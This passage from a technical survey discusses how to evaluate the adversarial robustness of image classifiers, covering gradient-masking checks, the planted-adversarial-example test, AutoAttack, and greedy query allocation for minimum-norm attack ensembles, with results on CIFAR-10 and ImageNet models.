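*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress the image before classifying it, uses a simpler control. For one of these defences, it replaced the gradient with random noise, and the attack did about as well as before. The real gradient had evidently helped the attack no more than noise did, so the study attributes that defence's apparent robustness to masking. If the attack had done better with the real gradient, that gradient would have contained some useful information, though perhaps far less than the attack needed.

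### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann and colleagues instead modify the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds one. For each test image, their standard version works as follows:

1. Choose 999 random points around the image, inside the $\ell_\infty$ budget, and one point at a corner of the allowed region.
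2. Run the image and all these points through the network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The image and the 999 inner points belong to one class, the corner point to the other. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Shift the new decision boundary until it almost touches the corner point, so that few other points count as adversarial. Rescale the logits to their original range.
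5. Run the original attack on the new model, starting from the image.

The layers before the last are unchanged, so anything in them that spoils the gradient remains. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. They also attack the new model with random points. If random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

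Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. Eleven evaluations failed, including the one for k-winners-take-all. Another of the failed evaluations was for a defence that nobody had yet broken. Its attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified models. The code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After the researchers froze these statistics and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack's success rate on the modified models rose to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

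Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation, since the two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One ran a working attack with the wrong labels. The attack moved images away from the model's prediction instead of the true class, so it corrected some of the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the modified models make no mistakes on the original images. In the other evaluation, random points succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

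Failing the test isn't fully conclusive either, because a planted target that is too small can be harder to find than the real model's adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack can't do that on any version where random points still mostly fail, it isn't strong enough to support a claim of robustness.

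The original experiments tested evaluations at fixed budgets. The idea should suit minimum-norm attacks even better, though this is an inference that the experiments did not test. The corner point lies at a known distance, so the attack should return that distance or less on every image. If it returns twice that distance, it has overshot the minimum by at least 100% on a model that shares nearly all its layers with the real one.

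The test has not become a universal standard. The recent studies above each use their own mix of checks, and *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic models, random models and newer kinds of system. It also cites work that traces overestimated robustness in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, to masking that appears under certain training settings, so an evaluator can't assume that an adversarially trained model is free of masking.

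### When the whole pool fails together

Most of these checks depend on one attack doing better than another, so they can miss a flaw in the gradient that misleads every attack. Suppose an image has a minimal distance of 0.10, but such a flaw causes four attacks to return 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.85. The spread is about 6% and every attack is close to the per-sample minimum, but that minimum is eight times the true distance. If this happens on most images, all four attacks can get high optimality scores.

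Something similar, though less extreme, has probably happened on the k-winners-take-all model itself. AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks, so APGD's score of 95.8 measures how close it came to the best result from attacks that all used the same jagged surface. The 100-step attack by Tramèr and colleagues used about 4 million queries per image, 2,000 times the AttackBench budget. In the repaired evaluation from the previous section, averaging broke many images that APGD could not. The frontier for this model therefore probably lies well above the true robustness curve, although nobody has measured by how much.

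Adding more gradient-based attacks to such a pool may not help, because they can all fail for the same reason. A decision-based attack or one with averaged gradients is more likely to find a smaller distance, if it gets enough queries. The planted-example test can reveal a shared failure even without a stronger attack, because it compares each result with a known answer. If every attack in the pool misses the planted examples, the attacks' agreement on the real model is not evidence that the distances are tight.

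## Which attacks should an ensemble contain, and how should it divide its queries?

Running every available attack with every restart gives the tightest distances but costs too much for routine use. Evaluators therefore run a smaller set, an ensemble, and keep the best result for each image. The best-known ensemble is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It tests one perturbation size at a time, with four attacks whose settings never change:

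- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, in a single run
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
- the targeted version of FAB, also with nine runs
- Square, the black-box attack that alters random patches, in one run of 5,000 queries

Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. This is equivalent to taking the per-sample minimum distance across the attacks and checking whether it is within the budget.

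Croce and Hein chose attacks that work in different ways. Any one of them can fail badly on some model, but when one does, another usually works. On the k-winners-take-all model, FAB failed on every image. The two versions of APGD left robust accuracies of 40.0% and 32.3%, Square left 20.4%, and the four together left 18.5%.

Attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on different images, but this usually matters less. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD alone and 59.53% under the full ensemble, AutoAttack, a difference of one image in 10,000. The largest gain from combining attacks in their main results was 2.2 points. Even so, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 models, and the drop was more than ten points for 13 of them.

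### What a fixed division of queries costs

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the model has classified correctly so far. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack adds. The table shows their $\ell_\infty$ results at 8/255 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for a conventional robust model and the k-winners-take-all model. The percentages include images that the model misclassifies without any attack, and the query counts are cumulative averages per image.

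| Attacks run so far | Conventional: misclassified | Conventional: queries | k-winners-take-all: misclassified | k-winners-take-all: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the conventional model, FAB and Square used almost four fifths of the queries and broke no further images. Results were nearly the same on two other conventional models. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square broke another 109 of the 1,000 images, but a single run missed some that it could break. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) gave Square 30 restarts, and that model's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

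Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models, and the full ensemble when an evaluator suspects gradient masking. But an evaluator may not suspect masking until Square has succeeded. Running Square on a small subset of the surviving images would be a compromise that takes little computation, though none of these studies tested it.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automate the choice of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method, AutoAE, repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ and one for $\ell_2$, each on an older robust model, and applied them to 45 defences from RobustBench. In 29 cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the best known value, mostly by less than 0.1 percentage points.

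Adaptive AutoAttack (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*) searches for new attacks for each defence. It combines attack algorithms, losses and changes to the network, such as removing a layer that spoils the gradient. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a different method with almost the same name. This method learns good starting points for each model and stops attacking images that look hard to break, so it takes about a tenth as many steps as AutoAttack.

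All of these methods work at a fixed perturbation budget, where giving up on hard images makes sense because an image that survives counts the same however close the attack came. But a robustness curve requires a distance for every image, including the hard ones.

### Dividing a budget among minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues build ensembles that approximate the whole attack frontier. Here a run means one attack with one starting point and, if it is targeted, one target class. Let $q_r$ be the number of queries that run $r$ gets, and $\bar s(q)$ the ensemble's optimality score averaged over a set of models. The task is

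$$\max_{q}\ \bar s(q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r q_r \le Q, \qquad q_r \le 1000 ,$$

where $Q$ is the total budget per image. A run with $q_r = 0$ is left out, so the solution determines both the members and their shares. Trying every allocation is impossible, because the number of allocations grows exponentially with the number of runs. Scionis and colleagues use a greedy procedure instead:

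1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its queries to every higher level among 100, 200, …, 1,000 that still fits the total budget.
3. Divide the resulting gain in mean score by the number of added queries, and make the change with the largest quotient.
4. Repeat until nothing fits or no change raises the score.

In symbols, the quotient for raising run $r$ from $q_r$ to $\hat q$ queries is

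$$g_{r,\hat q} = \frac{\bar s(q') - \bar s(q)}{\hat q - q_r},$$

where $q'$ is the allocation after the change. The procedure has to look at all higher levels because a run can improve in jumps. If an attack finds nothing useful in its first 500 queries and a very small perturbation at 600, an extra 100 queries would look worthless at the start, while 600 might look like a bargain.

Two further rules are that a restart can get queries only if the ordinary run of the same attack gets some, and that a run aimed at a less likely class can't get more queries than the run aimed at the next more likely class.

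Scionis and colleagues ran every attack once for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, and stored the distance after every ten queries. They could then score any candidate allocation by looking up stored distances and taking minima, without attacking the models again. A run with 100 queries is the first 50 steps of a 500-step run, so a user can stop early and continue later.

### The pool, including a minimum-norm APGD

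The pool contains seven attacks. PDPGD and FMN cover all four norms, ALMA covers $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, PDGD and DDN cover only $\ell_2$, and σ-zero covers only $\ell_0$. The seventh, APGD-min, covers $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Scionis and colleagues wrote it because APGD is among the best attacks in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ but needs a fixed perturbation budget.

APGD-min replaces the binary search over budgets with a separate radius for each image, which it adjusts during a single run. It sets and adjusts this radius much as FMN does, and changes the step size in proportion. When it halves the step size at a checkpoint, it returns to its best adversarial example. One version uses the cross-entropy loss and the other uses the DLR loss.

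Each attack has one untargeted run and nine targeted runs, and all except ALMA and DDN also have five random restarts. Counting the two losses of APGD-min separately, the $\ell_2$ pool has 95 runs, or up to 95,000 queries per image. The largest ensemble has a budget of 12,000 queries, about an eighth of that. Almost all attacks ran at their default settings, so better tuning might change both the frontier and the selection.

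Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. They recorded the greedy allocation when it reached 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger allocation contains the smaller ones, so someone who has run the smallest can extend it without starting again.

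### Which attacks the procedure selected

The table adds up the queries for each attack, including its restarts and targeted runs, and combines the two losses of APGD-min.

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero 3,200; PDPGD 600; FMN 200 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| $\ell_1$ | APGD-min 2,900; PDPGD 800; FMN 300 | APGD-min 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
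| $\ell_2$ | APGD-min 1,600; PDGD 1,400; ALMA 1,000 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGD-min 2,900 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | APGD-min 3,200; FMN 800 | APGD-min 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

The greedy procedure never picks DDN, although DDN shares the highest global score for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench. The procedure selects runs by how much they add to those already chosen, and DDN may find small perturbations on much the same images as ALMA, PDGD and APGD-min. With a slightly different set of models, it might have picked DDN early and left out one of the others.

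ALMA, by contrast, had a poor average in AttackBench because it did badly on unusual models, but it led on the diffusion-trained model. Most of the 17 models here are conventionally trained for robustness, so a full run of ALMA is worthwhile. An ensemble chosen on models like k-winners-take-all would probably be different.

Some members get very few queries. The ordinary FMN run gets 100 in all three tiers for $\ell_1$ and 200 for $\ell_0$. Scionis and colleagues explain that running such members longer rarely improves the distance for any image. Splitting the budget equally would therefore waste queries on them. The small share may also reflect FMN's step schedule, since its step size has hardly begun to shrink after 50 of 500 steps. A run designed to finish in 50 steps might contribute more, but the pool didn't include one.

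At larger budgets, most queries go to repeated runs of attacks already in the ensemble. At 12,000 queries, restarts and targeted runs take between 72% and 85% of the total, depending on the norm. At 4,000 queries, the ensembles contain no targeted runs, and restarts take between 38% and 60%. Once an ensemble has a few different algorithms, adding another starting point or target class often helps more than adding another algorithm.

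### Why each addition helps less

The invented distances used earlier to explain the optimality score also illustrate the diminishing returns from adding attacks. DDN, FAB and Carlini–Wagner each score 0.9375 on the five images. Any two together score 0.979 and all three score 1, so the second attack adds 0.042 and the third adds 0.021, whatever the order.

This pattern holds for any pool of fixed runs. Let $\varepsilon_0$ again be the largest per-sample minimum in the whole pool, and let $v_r(x) = \varepsilon_0 - \min(d_r(x), \varepsilon_0)$, which is larger when run $r$ finds a smaller perturbation for image $x$. The score of a set of runs $S$ on one model is then

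$$s(S) = \frac{\sum_x \max_{r \in S} v_r(x)}{\sum_x \max_{r \in \text{pool}} v_r(x)},$$

with both sums over the correctly classified images. The denominator doesn't depend on $S$. Adding a run $r$ to $S$ raises the numerator by

$$\sum_x \max\Big(0,\ v_r(x) - \max_{t \in S} v_t(x)\Big).$$

The term being subtracted never falls as $S$ grows, so the same run never adds more to a larger $S$. Functions with this property are called submodular. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (2025) gives the standard version of the sum in the numerator, in which each customer uses the best of several open facilities, and opening one more helps less when many are already open. Here the images are the customers and the runs are the facilities. Averaging over models preserves submodularity. Liu, Peng and Tang prove the corresponding result for AutoAE, where each image counts only as broken or not.

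The argument applies only when the runs are fixed in advance. It doesn't cover an attack that starts from another attack's result, because the second run then depends on the first.

The measured scores level off in the same way. In $\ell_1$, the mean score on the 13 test models rises from 97.8% at 4,000 queries to 98.6% at 8,000 and 98.9% at 12,000. In $\ell_2$, it rises from 98.8% to 99.4% and 99.6% at the same query counts.

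### What greedy selection guarantees

If every run used the same number of queries, repeatedly adding the run that most improves the score would achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) attributes this result to Nemhauser and colleagues, who proved it in 1978.

The guarantee no longer holds when runs use different numbers of queries. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (2026) points out that choosing by gain per unit of budget can be arbitrarily bad, because a small item can use up budget that a more valuable one needed. Suppose the budget is 1,000 queries. Run A uses 100 and would raise the score by 0.011, while run B uses all 1,000 and would raise it by 0.10. The greedy rule takes A because it has the better ratio, which leaves too few queries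 for B, so the ensemble gains 0.011 instead of 0.10.

The usual remedy is to keep the better of the greedy set and the best single item. This guarantees about 42.9% of the optimum, and *Greedy+Singleton* proves that the method has no higher guarantee. Running the greedy rule from every possible starting set of up to three items and keeping the best outcome is slower but restores the full 63% guarantee.

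Scionis and colleagues use neither remedy and describe their procedure as a heuristic. In their setting the failure can't be as extreme, because no single change costs more than 1,000 queries and the smallest tier has 4,000. Every change fits until 3,000 queries are gone. The proof for AutoAE can be adapted to show that a greedy change costing $c$ queries closes at least a fraction $c/Q$ of the remaining gap to the best allocation. After 3,000 of 4,000 queries, at most $e^{-0.75}$, or 47%, of the gap is left, which guarantees 53% of the best score. (This calculation ignores the rule that a restart requires an ordinary run, which can hide a good restart behind a poor first run.)

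The scores limit how much a better allocation could gain much more tightly than these worst-case bounds do. On the 17 models used for selection, the 12,000-query ensembles average at least 99.0% in every norm. No allocation can score above 100%, so a perfect one would gain at most one point. At 4,000 queries, the gain would be at most about 2.5 points. Both figures are relative to this pool.

### Results on the models held back for testing

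Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 models not used in the selection. The mean scores on these models differed from those on the other 17 by less than 0.4 points in every norm and tier. The next table shows the results in the three norms that AutoAttack covers.

| | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
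| Mean score, 4,000-query ensemble | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Mean score, 12,000-query ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models where the 12,000-query ensemble's score is at least as high | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Mean advantage in robust accuracy at the usual budget (points) | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Models where its robust accuracy is at least as low | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

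The last two rows use the perturbation budgets researchers normally use for AutoAttack, such as 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images, one image is 0.1 percentage points, so AutoAttack's average lead in $\ell_\infty$ is two images per model and its largest is nine.

The advantage in $\ell_2$, which averages 1.5 points, is also uneven across models. Three ImageNet models, with advantages of 3.9 to 4.8 points, account for almost two thirds of it. The average across the other ten models is 0.7 points.

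Much may also depend on which perturbations the models were trained to resist. Twelve of the 13 test models were trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and the other against $\ell_0$ perturbations, so none was trained specifically for $\ell_2$, but four of the 17 selection models were. On three of those four, AutoAttack and the 12,000-query ensemble give the same $\ell_2$ robust accuracy, and on the fourth they differ by one image. AutoAttack seems to do worse than the ensemble mainly when it tests a model in a norm other than the one the model was trained for, a kind of test the usual leaderboards don't run.

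In $\ell_0$ there is no AutoAttack result to compare with. The 12,000-query ensemble scores between 98.1% and 99.8% on the 13 models.

The two methods also differ in how many queries they need. AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds, so it needs few queries to test a weak model. At the usual $\ell_2$ budgets it needed between 372 and 7,006 queries per image on the test models. A minimum-norm ensemble keeps searching for smaller perturbations on every image, but its 12,000 queries yield the whole robust-accuracy curve. Someone who only wants the robust accuracy at 8/255 has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

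### Is the comparison with AutoAttack fair?

AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curves by running it at ten budgets per model and joining the results with straight lines. They took nine of the budgets from percentiles of the frontier distances and added the usual budget. Where a curve falls steeply and then flattens, a straight line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

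The error could be as large as the differences in the table. Suppose a model classifies every clean image correctly, and its per-sample minima average 1.0 and reach 6.0 for the most robust image. Suppose also that AutoAttack leaves 10% of the images unbroken at 2.0 and none at 6.0, the next grid point. The line between these two points adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.10 \times 4.0 = 0.20$ to the area under the curve. If AutoAttack could break those images at budgets averaging 2.8, the correct contribution would be $0.10 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The excess of 0.12, divided by the score's denominator of 5.0, lowers AutoAttack's score by 2.4 points.

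This example is invented, and a well-placed grid point near the end of the curve would remove most of the error. A curve that bends the other way would even favour AutoAttack. But AutoAttack's average deficits are only 1.1, 2.4 and 0.3 points, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that the ensembles are better. The results at the usual budgets, which involve no interpolation, support the ensembles' advantage in $\ell_2$ and, to a lesser degree, in $\ell_1$, but not in $\ell_\infty$, where AutoAttack is slightly ahead.

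The frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensemble's members. This matters little when comparing the ensemble with AutoAttack, because their scores have the same denominator. If a stronger attack lowered the frontier without moving its endpoint $\varepsilon_0$, both scores would shrink by the same factor and their order would stay the same. But because the frontier comes from this pool, a score like 99.6% means only that the ensemble nearly matches the rest of the pool, whose attacks all follow gradients. In $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack broke more images than the ensemble at the usual budget on eight of the 13 models, so the ensemble still misses some perturbations that other attacks find.

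The lack of a black-box attack matters most for models with gradient masking, which Scionis and colleagues say their ensembles don't evaluate faithfully. They suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool. The greedy procedure could handle these because it needs only distances and query counts.

Scionis and colleagues test their allocation against AutoAttack but not against a simpler ensemble, such as one that splits queries equally among four or five strong attacks. Their results show that the ensembles work well, but not how much of this is due to the greedy allocation. Since returns diminish so quickly, an ensemble chosen sensibly by hand might perform almost as well.

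### Rejecting a weaker model early

With nested tiers, an evaluator can stop early when a new model is clearly worse than an established one. Each added query either reduces an image's smallest distance or leaves it unchanged, so the robustness curve never rises as the budget grows. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the established model's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 queries can't raise it.

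Scionis and colleagues give an $\ell_\infty$ example with two CIFAR-10 models, labelled C6 and C9. C6 was trained on extra generated images, and C9 on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations together. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, C6 has a robust accuracy of 66.7% after 12,000 queries, and C9 has 36.0% after 4,000. C9's robust accuracy is also lower at every other perturbation budget, so an evaluator looking for a model better than C6 can reject C9 after a third of the queries.

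If the new model's curve is above the established model's after 4,000 queries, or the two cross, the evaluator has to continue because the new curve may still fall.

Early rejection also relies on the established model's curve, which is an upper bound too. Scionis and colleagues conclude from the example that C9 is less robust than C6 at every perturbation size, but it shows only that C9 will still have the lower curve after 12,000 queries each. A stronger attack could lower C6's curve further, and if C6 masked its gradients, an evaluator might reject the better model. This is unlikely here because the gap is 30 points, and AutoAttack gives nearly the same results, with robust accuracies of 66.5% for C6 and 35.5% for C9. For two models a few points apart, it would be safer to test the established model with a different kind of attack before rejecting the new one.
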